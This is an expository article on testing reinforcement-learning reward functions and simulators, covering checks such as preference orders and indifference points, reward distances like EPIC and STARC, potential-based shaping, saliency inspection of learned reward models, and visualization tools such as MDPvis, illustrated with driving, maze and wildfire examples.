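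Participants still strongly preferred goals to rewards. In the main study, 87% found goals easier to specify and 73% found them more intuitive. Writing a goal took 82 seconds on average, compared with 149 for a reward, and participants rated the mental demand at 9.4 out of 20 for goals and 12.7 for rewards. In the prediction task, neither time nor mental demand differed significantly, but 87% again found goals easier.

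The tasks may have made rewards look safer than they are. Rani and colleagues note that the agent cannot get stuck in a loop in these tasks, so points for holding the suitcase do little harm. The race car also received a reward for an intermediate step, reaching a checkpoint, but its best policy was to circle forever.

Converting a correct goal into a reward can also introduce errors. Rani and colleagues propose giving a fixed reward for each goal fact that is true when the agent exits, and they argue that the result is always a correct reward. The delivery van is a counterexample. If "parcel at house" and "van at depot" each give a reward of 1, the van can exit immediately and receive 1, because it is already at the depot. Completing the delivery takes four steps and then gives a reward of 2, which is worth 2γ⁴ at the start. That is more than 1 only if the discount factor γ is above about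 0.84, so with a lower discount factor the best policy is to exit without delivering the parcel.

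## Testing a reward function before training

Designers can often find a fault like the one in the van's reward without training an agent. A return is a sum, so they can imagine a run, add up its rewards and see whether the total makes sense. The more common test is to train a policy and watch its rollouts, but a weak learner can make a sound reward look faulty. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a faulty reward looks sound if its errors lie outside the situations tested. Suppose people prefer outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent will go to A while it can, but if A becomes unavailable after training, it will go to C instead of B.

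### Eight checks for a written reward

Knox and colleagues put together eight checks that need little more than pencil and paper, and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of behaving, and nobody has shown that this is harmless |
| Preference order | People agree that one run is better than another, but the worse run has the higher return |
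| Indifference points | A gamble has a good expected return at odds that people would refuse |
| Learnable loopholes | A pattern of bad behaviour raises the return |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about has no effect on the return |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome, which then counts twice |
| Trial-and-error design | The designers changed the reward until one learner behaved well |
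| Incomplete description | The write-up leaves out the reward, discount, stopping rule or time step |

Knox and colleagues treat a failure on any of the first four checks as a fault in the reward, and a failure on the others as a warning.

Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping, and two more arguably did. They rewarded cars for passing other vehicles, keeping away from them or steering straight. None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail came with an explanation of which terms were shaping and which measured the task itself. The two can be hard to tell apart. A penalty for using fuel, like one for changing lanes, might discourage a car from moving out of danger. But people do want to save fuel, and with the right weights the penalty for a collision far exceeds the penalty for fuel. Nobody wants a car to stay in its lane for its own sake, so an agent that gives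 up safety to do so gains nothing people value.

Passenger comfort is a typical missing attribute. If the reward counts only progress, the car isn't penalized for braking and accelerating sharply. Redundant attributes are harder to spot. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both count the damage a crash does to the car, but both are needed because only the first covers injuries and only the second covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into separate harms and removing repair costs from it.

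All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error. This can produce a reward that suits only one learner and one length of training. A later study of practitioners by Booth and colleagues found rewards that worked well with one learner and poorly with another. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when designers are tuning a separate shaping reward, or when a trained agent's behaviour has changed the designers' understanding of the task.

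### Crashing, parking and arriving

Two imagined drives are enough to test the preference order, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Presumably everyone affected would rather leave it parked, so parking should have the higher return.

Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the example of a reward of 1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. Driving four steps and then crashing returns 3, while staying parked for five steps returns 0. Knox and colleagues found the same mistake in published rewards. They could compare crashing with staying parked for nine of the ten papers they studied in detail, and crashing had the higher return in seven. One of the seven, by Min and colleagues (2019), gives (*v* − 40)/40 per step, where *v* is the speed in km/h between 40 and 80,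 and −10 for a collision. A car at 80 km/h earns 1 per step, so after eleven steps it has earned more than a collision subtracts.

A reward can rank these two drives correctly and still favour far too much risk. To find out how much, the designers add a third drive, in which the car arrives safely, and look for the success rate *p* at which driving and parking have the same expected return. This is the indifference point:

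*p* × (return from arriving) + (1 − *p*) × (return from crashing) = return from parking.

Suppose a driving policy receives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. If *p* is the probability of arriving safely, driving and parking have equal expected returns when 10*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 0. This gives *p* = 5/6, or five safe arrivals for every crash. On a 10 km route, the five arrivals cover 50 km and the crashed drive covers 5 km, assuming it ends halfway, so the break-even rate is one crash per 55 km. A policy that crashes once every 60 km therefore has a positive expected return, and an optimiser would choose it over staying parked.

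Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the published rewards and compared the results with estimates for human drivers. They took the distance that Americans aged 16 and 17 drive per police-reported collision and allowed for a 37-fold increase in risk when drunk. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers and still be acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety does not apply. Knox and colleagues describe the human figures as very rough bounds, but an error of a few times would not close a 2,000-fold gap.

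Correcting the risk can require a surprisingly large penalty. To break even at one crash per 100,000 km on the same 10 km route, the return from a crash would have to be about −100,000. An agent that is still learning to drive may stay parked to avoid that penalty. Knox also warns about clipping, in which the learning program cuts every reward to fit a fixed range. If that range is −1 to 1, an arrival worth 1 keeps its value, but a collision worth −1,000,000 becomes −1. The break-even point then falls to one crash per 15 km, although the reward table as written still looks very cautious.

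Knox and colleagues calculate these returns without a discount factor. Designers who train with one should recalculate the returns using it, because the crash comes last and discounting therefore shrinks its penalty the most.

A loophole is also an error of preference order, but designers usually need to see an agent's behaviour before they know which two runs to compare. With some imagination, they can find a loophole on paper. Min and colleagues' reward also gives 0.5 for overtaking. Suppose a car at 80 km/h has just passed a slightly slower one in the next lane, and can fall behind it again by driving at 78 km/h for five steps. Slowing down loses 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 in reward, and overtaking again adds 0.5. Unless the program counts each vehicle only once, the car can increase its total reward by passing the same vehicle repeatedly. Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes of this kind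 in the behaviour the driving papers reported. They suspect that trial-and-error tuning had removed the obvious ones, which would leave subtler ones that reduce performance without dominating it.

These checks are easier when the return has a plain meaning. If the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, the undiscounted return is the negative of the travel time. If the reward is 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning. Knox contrasts these with a reward of 1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. The return is then the number of steps towards the goal, which an agent can increase by stepping back and approaching again.

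### Scoring a reward against people's rankings

Checking pairs one at a time finds faults but doesn't show whether one draft of a reward is better than another. Muslimani and colleagues combine the comparisons into a single number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person who knows the task ranks pairs of runs, or pairs of gambles between runs. The designer then ranks the same pairs by expected return and counts four things:

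- *P*, the pairs on which the two rankings agree;
- *Q*, the pairs on which they disagree;
- *X*, the pairs tied only by return;
- *Y*, the pairs tied only in the person's ranking.

The coefficient is (*P* − *Q*) ÷ √((*P* + *Q* + *X*)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*)). It runs from −1, when every pair is reversed, to 1, when every pair agrees.

We can add to the driving example a gamble that ends in arrival 90% of the time and in a crash 10% of the time. A cautious person would rank arriving first, then parking, then the gamble, then a certain crash. With a crash reward of −50, the gamble's expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which puts it above parking. The two rankings match on five of the six pairs and differ on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The table shows what happens as the penalty grows.

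| Return from a crash | Return from the gamble | Coefficient | Break-even on a 10 km route |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 0.67 | one crash per 55 km |
| −90 | 0 (tied with parking) | 0.91 | one crash per 95 km |
| −100 | −1 | 1.00 | one crash per 105 km |

The reward in the last row has a perfect score but would still give dangerous driving a higher return than parking. The coefficient covers only the pairs that somebody ranked, and nobody ranked a gamble with better odds. If the person also ranks a one-in-a-thousand risk of crashing below parking, the coefficient drops to 0.8, because that gamble returns 9.89, more than parking does. The coefficient also counts every pair equally, so ranking a crash above an arrival lowers it no more than swapping two drives of almost the same quality.

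For this reason, Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking different kinds of runs, such as runs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their test domain, coefficients from 12 runs correlated closely with those from 1,200.

A study with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners tested whether the coefficient helps people choose a reward function. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world where an agent should spend as little time hungry as possible but can't eat while thirsty. Participants saw a ranking of 12 runs and chose between two ready-made reward functions. Without the coefficient, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and over half of them did no better than chance. With it, they picked correctly 93% of the time, or 95% when they also saw a plot comparing the two rankings. Their ratings of mental workload fell from 3.19 to below 2 on a seven-point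 scale. Three of the 11 made no mistakes even without the coefficient. The task was easier than real reward design in one respect, because the ranking came from the domain's own performance measure and participants didn't have to produce it.

Choosing between two rewards is also easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. All 11 watched pairs of clips that a domain expert had ranked, and saw each clip's return change as they adjusted the weights. Six also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Agents trained on those six practitioners' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five (p = 0.042).

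The group without the coefficient could have calculated it from the returns on the screen, so the advantage came from having it displayed. But the groups were so small that a few people could determine the result. The standard error for the group of five was 0.20, the largest possible for five success rates averaging 20%, which implies that roughly one reward worked and four failed almost completely. Agents trained on the simulator's default reward landed every time. Design was still slow with the coefficient, as participants who had it changed their weights 44 times on average.

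### How a correct reward table can look wrong

Another check is to draw the reward, for instance by colouring each step on a map by its reward. This works badly for some correct rewards, because reward functions that look very different can have the same best policy. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy. Adding the same number to every reward is harmless only if all runs last equally long. In a maze that gives −1 per step until the exit, adding 2 makes every step give +1, and the agent then does best by never leaving.

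Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a less obvious harmless change in 1999, potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential. For a step from *s* to *s′*, the shaped reward is

*R′*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

For example, suppose a corridor has three states, a start, a middle and a goal. Stepping into the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other step gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The potentials of the start, middle and goal are 0, 5 and 0.

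| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle to goal | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| Stay in the middle | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Middle back to start | 0 | −5 | −5 |

Under the shaped reward, the best policy is still to walk straight to the goal, even though a coloured map of that reward would make reaching the middle look like the aim and reaching the goal look like a serious mistake. From the start, this policy returns 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, the same as before shaping. From the middle, stepping into the goal returns −4, standing still for ever returns −0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = −5, and going back to the start before walking to the goal returns −4.19. All three returns are 5 lower than under the original reward, so their order is the same.

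The additions cancel because the agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving. Over a whole run, the only terms left are the potential of the first state, which the policy can't affect, and the discounted potential of the last. In a task that ends, the final states must therefore have a potential of zero, a condition that Jenner and Gleave (2022) state in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*. If the goal had a potential of −10, stepping into it from the middle would give a reward of 1 − 9 − 5 = −13, and the agent would do better to stand still for ever.

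Editing a shaped reward table by eye can make looping more rewarding than finishing. Suppose a designer sees no reason for the penalty of 5 for walking back to the start and sets that entry to 0. Going back and forth then earns 4.5 every two steps, for a return of about 23.7, compared with 0.9 for finishing. The looping race track had the same flaw, because its checkpoint rewarded the car for arriving and took nothing back when it left.

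Gleave and colleagues report that Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that any added reward that isn't potential-based will change the best policy for some task. Such a reward may be harmless in the task at hand, but the designers would have to show that separately.

Shaping also limits which runs people can compare. In the corridor, a run from the middle originally returns 1 and a run from the start returns 0.9. Shaping changes the first return to −4 and leaves the second at 0.9, which reverses their order. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping is guaranteed to leave the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient unchanged only when the two runs or gambles in each pair have the same starting distribution.

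### Distances between reward functions

Researchers have developed distances between reward functions that ignore harmless differences and capture serious ones. Subtracting one reward table from another doesn't separate the two. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that subtraction puts a reward and a large multiple of it far apart, although they rank all policies the same way. Subtraction also puts a reward and its exact opposite close together if all the numbers are tiny.

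Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first converts each reward into a standard form that has no trace of shaping. For a step from *s* to *s′*, the standard form is

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ × (average reward for steps out of *s′*) − (average reward for steps out of *s*) − γ × (average reward over all steps).

In the corridor, with all nine pairs of states weighted equally, the original entry for stepping from the middle into the goal becomes 1 + 0 − 0.33 − 0.10 = 0.57. The shaped entry becomes −4 + 1.35 + 3.17 + 0.05 = 0.57. Stepping from the start to the middle comes out at 0.20 in both versions, so the goal looks like the goal again. (The averages include steps that the corridor doesn't allow, such as leaving the goal.)

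EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It ranges from 0, for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, to a maximum of 1.

Comparing reward functions directly can reveal differences that no rollout in the training environment would show. Gleave and colleagues compared two reward functions on a three-by-three grid, one that marks out a path and one that puts a cliff beside it. If the agent always moves where it intends, both have the same best policy. If the floor is slippery, the best policy for the cliff reward takes a longer route. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

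Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits the damage from optimising the wrong reward, provided the steps used to measure it include those that the best policies take. They tested this in a maze by measuring each reward's distance from the true reward over the runs of an agent that moved at random. They then trained new agents on each reward and scored them by the true one, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

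| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | True return, original maze | True return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from true reward values | 0.036 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences between runs | 0.069 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
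| "Mirage", written by hand | 0.017 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance predicts the returns of all the learned rewards, but Gleave and colleagues designed another reward, Mirage, to defeat it. Mirage matches the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Random runs seldom reach that spot and expert runs almost never do, so a comparison based on either kind alone misses the error. An agent trained on Mirage goes straight to the spot. When the researchers mixed random and expert behaviour, the runs got round the wall and then wandered, and the distance rose to 0.397.

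Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC for counting some harmless differences between rewards. If an action leads to one of two equally likely states, rewards of 2 and 0 for those states are equivalent to a reward of 1 for each. Changing the reward for an impossible step is also harmless. Their STARC distances ignore these differences, as well as shaping and scale, and are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the return lost by optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

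STARC compares reward functions using the transition probabilities of one environment, while EPIC was designed to work without them. Which is better depends on where the agent will be used, because a reward for a step that is impossible in its current environment may matter if the agent later moves to one where the step is possible.

In larger problems, both distances have to be estimated from samples. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that exact EPIC needs every transition, so it is feasible only in small environments. Estimates can be badly off. When Skalse and colleagues compared a reward for a simulated robot arm with a shaped copy of itself, they estimated a distance of about 0.9, but the true distance is 0. Their estimates for rewards that did differ were 1.26 to 1.71, so the order was right even though the numbers were too high.

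Both distances compare two rewards, so designers can't use them to check whether a single reward is the right one. They can use them to confirm that a rewritten reward differs from an earlier, trusted version only in its shaping. Gleave and colleagues also suggest clustering rewards learned by different methods, reasoning that a large cluster is more likely to be correct. That reasoning is weaker if all the methods learned from data with the same gap.

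### Simplifying a reward before showing it

Jenner and Gleave use the same equivalence to make rewards readable. Their program searches for the potential that turns a given reward into the simplest equivalent one and displays the result. In one version, a reward is simple if most of its entries are close to zero, and in another, if it changes little from one step to the next.

On the corridor, the absolute values of the entries in the shaped table add up to 14. The smallest total any potential can give is 0.38. In the table with that total, the reward is 0 for both forward steps, −0.09 for staying at the start, −0.10 for staying in the middle and −0.19 for walking back. This table may be more useful for debugging than the one the designer first wrote, whose total is 1, because each negative entry is the return the agent would lose by making that mistake.

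Jenner and Gleave tried the method on a ten-by-ten grid whose reward was 1 at a single goal square. They disguised this reward with three kinds of shaping, one of them random, and each time the method recovered something close to the original. It helped much less with rewards learned from demonstrations or from preferences between runs. On the grid, these remained noisy and hard to read, although in Mountain Car, plots of the simplified reward over time were clearer. Since shaping couldn't account for the remaining noise, Jenner and Gleave conclude that it probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards.

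Equivalent rewards have the same best policy, but they aren't equally easy to learn from. The agent trains on the original reward, so it may settle on a policy you wouldn't expect from looking at the simplified one.

### Inspecting learned reward models

Many designers train a network, called a reward model, to predict rewards from examples such as people's choices between runs, rather than writing a reward function themselves. A reward model has no table of rewards to check, so designers have to find errors by studying the network.

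Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, made an early attempt to examine learned reward functions with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input to which a network's output is most sensitive. They made learning easier by training their models on the true reward values rather than on people's choices. In one grid world, the agent earned a reward of 1 for moving onto a green block, so the true reward depended on where the block was before the move and where the agent was after it. The saliency map showed that the model used almost nothing from the image of the grid before the move.

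This suggested that the model had instead learned to output 0 whenever a goal block was visible and 1 otherwise. The two rules usually give the same output because the agent hides the block by standing on it. Michaud and colleagues tested the idea with artificial images. When they removed the block, the output was close to 1, as if the agent had reached the goal. When they added a second block and placed the agent on the first, the output was close to 0. With many blocks, it was strongly negative.

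They found a similar shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the most salient region was the score display. The score changes at the moment the player earns a point, so the model only had to detect a change in those pixels. In Breakout, the displayed score changes one step too late to be useful, and the model relied on the ball's position instead.

Some of the models with shortcuts still trained good agents. In a new grid world with two blocks, the faulty model's outputs were far from the true rewards, yet agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. When the researchers removed the score from Seaquest, the model's output became much noisier, but an agent trained on it still achieved a somewhat comparable score. As with shaping, a large change in the rewards may leave the best policy much the same. The shortcut would matter in a world with, say, a switch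 that removed all the goal blocks, because the model would reward the agent for pressing it.

A saliency map is therefore better for suggesting a fault than for proving one. Testing the model on artificial inputs can confirm what it computes, but these inputs take longer to prepare, and someone still has to work out what a policy would gain from the error. A person also has to interpret the map. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers who use saliency maps on agents' policies generally inspect one trained agent by eye.

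Another approach is to describe the reward in terms of named features. Russell and Santos fitted decision trees to a learned reward and measured which features mattered most. Michaud and colleagues, who cite this work, object that a simplified copy of the reward may leave out the flaw that the designers are looking for.

This objection doesn't apply if the reward model is a weighted sum of features, since the designers can read the weights directly. Muslimani and colleagues (2026) trained such models for the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They ranked recorded races from aggressive to timid and had the program learn the weights for overtaking and collisions, with the other weights fixed. Both weights are 0.5 in the game's default reward. The program learned an overtaking weight of 2.7 and a collision penalty near zero from a preference for aggressive driving, and an overtaking weight of zero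 and a collision penalty of 2.4 from a preference for timid driving.

A designer could have predicted the results from those numbers before training any agent. The aggressive agents had significantly more collisions than agents trained on the default reward, and the timid ones attempted fewer overtakes and finished further back. A designer who wanted bold driving without contact would have seen that the near-zero penalty was a problem.

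The weights depend on the training method as well as on people's preferences. In another experiment, Muslimani and colleagues trained two models on 1,429 comparisons, all favouring the faster lap, to learn how much to reward progress along the track. The standard method for learning from preferences gave a weight of 0.5, below the default of 1. A method that maximises a smoothed version of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient gave 7.0, and its agents lapped about seven seconds faster. Both models misranked some pairs. Under the standard method, those errors kept lowering the weight until they cancelled the effect of the correctly ranked pairs. A designer who saw only the weight of 0.5 might have concluded that the people consulted cared little about speed.

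## Viewing many runs at once

The weights in a reward don't show how a policy will behave in a simulator with random events. A tester has to run the policy many times, because some faults, like the ignored noise setting in Mountain Car, don't show in any single run. Testers therefore need a way to view hundreds of rollouts together and pick out the few worth examining closely.

McGregor and colleagues interviewed researchers who work with MDPs and found a variety of home-made displays, but nobody who used a general-purpose one. They built MDPvis to fill that gap. It runs in a web browser and works with any simulator that can answer four kinds of request: for its list of settings, for a set of rollouts, for a newly optimised policy, and for the details of a single state.

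### Controls, charts and filters

The main example is a simulated forest. Whenever a fire starts, the policy either suppresses it or lets it burn. According to the live version of MDPvis, harvested timber earns reward and firefighting costs money. Letting a fire burn may destroy timber, but it also saves the cost of fighting it and clears fuel from the landscape.

Three panels of controls run along the top of the screen:

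- **Reward:** the amounts in the reward function, such as the value of timber.
- **Model:** the simulator's settings, including the length and number of runs and the starting states, along with settings for the optimiser.
- **Policy:** the numbers that define the decision rule. In the forest, each number sets how strongly one variable, such as the date, raises or lowers the chance of suppressing a fire.

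After changing a setting, the tester can generate new rollouts or run the optimiser again. A fourth panel keeps every earlier set of rollouts with its settings, so the tester can return to any of them. The policy panel is useful only if a person can interpret its numbers. People can't do this with a neural network, so the tester has to work from the rollouts.

Below the controls, histograms show how each variable is distributed across the runs at one time step. Fan charts show how the distribution changes over time. For each step, MDPvis marks the lowest and highest values of a variable, such as the area burned, and every tenth percentile between them. The shading darkens towards the median. The band is wider where the runs differ more.

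A fan chart doesn't show which run has which value at each step. Suppose ten cars drive on a two-lane road. In one simulation, five stay in the left lane and five in the right. In another, five start in each lane and all ten change lanes at every step. Both simulations have five cars in each lane at every step, so their histograms and fan charts are identical.

The tester can tell the two simulations apart with linked filters. When the tester selects a range of values on any chart, MDPvis redraws all the others with only the runs in that range. For example, if the tester keeps only the five cars in the left lane at step 10, all five are still in the left lane at step 11 in the first simulation, but all five are in the right lane in the second. Once only a few runs remain, MDPvis draws each as a separate line. Clicking a line shows pictures of that run's states, which for the forest are maps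 of timber and fuel.

Comparison mode subtracts the percentiles of one set of rollouts from those of another. Two identical sets give a flat line at zero. The sets should contain the same number of runs, because the outer edges of a fan chart depend on that number. An event that happens in 1% of runs has a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 50 runs and a 99% chance in 500, so the larger set would look more extreme even under the same policy.

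All this requires a fast simulator. The full wildfire model is too slow to run for every policy a tester might try, so researchers connected MDPvis to a program that assembles rollouts from a database of recorded transitions. But those rollouts can contain only transitions that someone has already simulated.

### Twenty-six questions and an order for asking them

McGregor and colleagues drew up 26 testing questions from the wildfire project and their interviews. They sorted the questions into six groups that other researchers had devised for studying how a program's settings affect its output.

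| Group | Questions |
|---|---|
| Fitting (5) | Does the reward function give the expected rewards? Do the rewards reflect stakeholders' preferences? Are the simulated states realistic? Are their distributions realistic? Does the historical policy produce the historical results? |
| Outliers (3) | Do runs that break the program differ from runs that finish? Does the policy exploit a modelling choice? Are the most extreme transitions realistic? |
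| Partition (6) | What is the state of the world when the simulator breaks? Does one policy risk catastrophe more often despite a better average? Do its choices of action make sense? Does the optimised policy realistically outperform a hand-written one? Are individual transitions realistic? Do different policies lead to different states, as expected? |
| Optimisation (4) | Can a person beat the optimised policy by changing its settings? Has the optimiser reached a local optimum? Is that optimum acceptable? Is the optimiser using computation efficiently? |
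| Uncertainty (2) | What states are possible at a given step, and how likely are they? How certain is the policy about a particular choice? |
| Sensitivity (6) | Do small changes in the settings produce very different outcomes? Do they produce different policies? Do different policies earn their reward from different parts of the reward function? Does the policy respond properly when the reward changes? How do the outcomes of different policies differ? Which variables influence the policy most? |

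A tester can turn these questions into a procedure by checking the simulator before the optimiser:

1. Run simple fixed policies, such as suppressing every fire, and check the rewards and states that result. If there are historical records, run the historical policy too and convert each simulated value into its percentile in the records. If the simulator reproduces history, a tenth of the runs fall below the historical 10th percentile at every step, a fifth below the 20th, and so on. The fan chart then consists of flat, evenly spaced lines.
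2. Filter to the most extreme runs, and to any that broke the program, and open their pictures. A large fire, for instance, should stop at a firebreak left by an earlier one.
3. Compare two fixed policies under the same random seed. Letting every fire burn should burn more land at first and less later, as the fuel runs out. Variables that the policy can't influence should not differ at all.
4. Run the optimiser, then try to beat its policy by hand.
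5. Filter by action to see what the policy responds to. In the forest, it should let more fires burn at the start and end of the season than in the dry middle. If the dates of suppressed and unsuppressed fires look alike, the policy isn't using the date.
6. Change the rewards and the simulator slightly, optimise again and compare the results.

McGregor and colleagues advise against relying on a policy that changes when the rewards change slightly. But the change can be harmless if two policies have almost the same value. A tiny adjustment to the rewards can then switch which one ranks higher, and choosing either one loses little value.

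After each repair, the tester has to generate new rollouts and repeat the earlier checks. The question about exploiting a modelling choice, which covers reward hacking, has no set procedure. McGregor and colleagues say only that finding such a problem requires exploration.

### What the wildfire team found

McGregor and colleagues tried MDPvis on a wildfire simulator that the forestry economists on their team were developing. The simulator combines models of fire spread, plant growth, weather, firefighting and timber harvests. The first time the economists used the tool, they found faults related to most of the 26 questions.

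The team found a fault in how fire spread by filtering 200 runs of 60 years each down to the ones with the largest fires and looking at the pictures. The largest fire had a straight edge because the simulator was not spreading fire east or south from the point of ignition. In small fires, rectangular timber harvests broke up the landscape and hid the fault. A chart of the area burned would not have revealed it either, because it doesn't show direction.

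The team found another fault when it compared a policy of suppressing every fire with one of letting every fire burn. Both sets of runs used the same random seed, so the weather should have been identical, but it differed slightly because the simulator drew random numbers differently depending on the action.

Suppose, for example, that the generator's first three numbers are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, and that each year's weather and each attempt to suppress a fire use one number. If one policy lets the first year's fire burn, the second year's weather uses 0.7. If another policy suppresses that fire, the attempt uses 0.7 and the second year's weather uses 0.9. Comparing the two policies then mixes the effect of suppression with the effect of different weather. McGregor and colleagues point out that fire managers could in effect choose the weather by trying policies until they got the best possible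 conditions. Giving the weather its own stream of random numbers would prevent this.

Here the charts varied when they should have been the same. The Mountain Car fault was the reverse. The fan chart of the car's position was a single line when it should have been a band. A single line can also be correct, so the tester has to know how much variation to expect. The HIV simulation, for example, is deterministic, so under a deterministic policy all the simulated patients should have the same history.

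The team improved the optimised policies by hand, which meant that the optimiser had not reached even a local optimum. The suspected division by zero had appeared when they optimised with longer rollouts.

### When the strange result was right

In the comparison of fixed policies, letting every fire burn had a higher expected reward than suppressing every fire, although real forest managers suppress the vast majority. Either the simulator's rewards were badly balanced, or the managers' usual practice was far from the best one.

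In an earlier account of the study, *Facilitating Testing and Debugging of Markov Decision Processes with Interactive Visualization*, McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues did not settle the matter and called for a critical evaluation of the simulator. They also noticed that the timber harvest was much the same under different policies, but could not tell whether this was a modelling error or whether suppression has little long-run effect on harvests.

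By the time of the later account, the team had filtered the runs to those with the largest fires and found part of the explanation. The simulator limits each harvest according to how fast the trees are growing. Rapid new growth after a large fire raises that limit, so the harvest reward goes up immediately. At this point the result looked like a loophole in the harvest rule.

Further comparisons, after the team had repaired other bugs, showed that the policy significantly affected harvests only when old forest dominated the landscape and the trees stopped growing. This rarely happened. If the harvest is worth about the same amount *H* under either policy, and suppression costs *C*, then letting fires burn earns *H* and suppressing them earns *H* − *C*. The optimiser has no trade-off to make. (This is consistent with the jump in harvests after large fires only if those jumps hardly changed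 the total.)

The team then used MDPvis with other simulators of wildfire on US federal land and concluded that the result accurately reflected the real trade-offs there. The apparent bug was the correct answer to the problem they had posed. For a more interesting research question, they would have to model privately managed land or study several levels of harvest.

This conclusion calls for caution because agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than agreement with real forests, especially if the simulators share the same harvest rule. It also depends on what the reward includes. McGregor and colleagues list homeowners in the region among the people a policy affects, but a reward based only on timber and firefighting costs doesn't account for burned houses. A display of rollouts can't reveal that omission unless the simulator tracks houses.

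The study is weak evidence that MDPvis makes debugging faster. The economists were co-authors, the student who programmed MDPvis worked alongside them, and no control group searched the same simulator with ordinary tools. Nobody knows how many bugs they missed. There is stronger evidence that the faults were real, because anyone can check a straight-edged fire or a change in the weather without relying on MDPvis.

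### Displays for agents with neural networks

MDPvis works best when a state consists of named variables. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the agent sees only the screen, so McGregor and colleagues plotted how closely each frame matched a chosen picture. Later tools are mostly for agents with neural networks, and they differ in which part of the record they display.

One approach is to display the sequence of actions. In *DQNViz*, Wang, Gou and colleagues studied a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the Q-value of each action, as it learned the game Breakout. They wrote each game as a string of digits, one per paddle move, and searched the strings with regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. One pattern finds a paddle that moves right and then left at least five times in a row. The searches found games in which the paddle kept switching direction or repeated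 the same loop without making progress.

During training, the agent took a random action on 5% of steps to explore. Random actions can break a loop, but they can also make the paddle miss the ball. Wang and colleagues therefore tried using random actions only when a pattern showed that the agent was stuck. Over 25,000 steps, averaged across ten runs, their agent took 503 random actions and scored 4,899 points. The agent with a fixed rate of 5% took 1,269 and scored 4,199. An agent with a fixed rate of 2% took 492, almost as many as Wang and colleagues' agent, but scored 3,781, so the timing of the random actions probably made the difference between those two.

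Displays can also compare agents trained on different rewards, whose scores can't be compared directly. In *ReLVis*, Saldanha, Praggastis and colleagues (2019) draw each run as a small squiggle that traces its states on a two-dimensional map. In Mountain Car, they compared a reward given only at the goal with one equal to the car's height at each step. The squiggles for the height reward were longer and more varied. Plots of the actions showed that this was because agents with the height reward pushed mostly towards the goal, while agents with the goal-only reward first backed up the opposite hill, as the task requires.

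*Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020) describes Vizarel, a tool that displays the replay buffer, the store of past steps that many agents learn from. Each step is a point on a map, and the point's size depends on the step's temporal-difference (TD) error. The TD error is the difference between the agent's estimate of a Q-value and a newer estimate, which is the reward it received plus γ times the value of the next state. Selecting a point shows the run it came from.

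In a walkthrough with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the TD errors varied widely. Deshpande and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was overestimating values and suggested algorithms that reduce the problem, but they didn't report retraining the robot to confirm the diagnosis. Large errors can also have other causes, such as random rewards. If a fair coin toss gives a reward of 0 or 10, the correct estimate is 5, and it will be off by 5 on every toss however long the agent trains.

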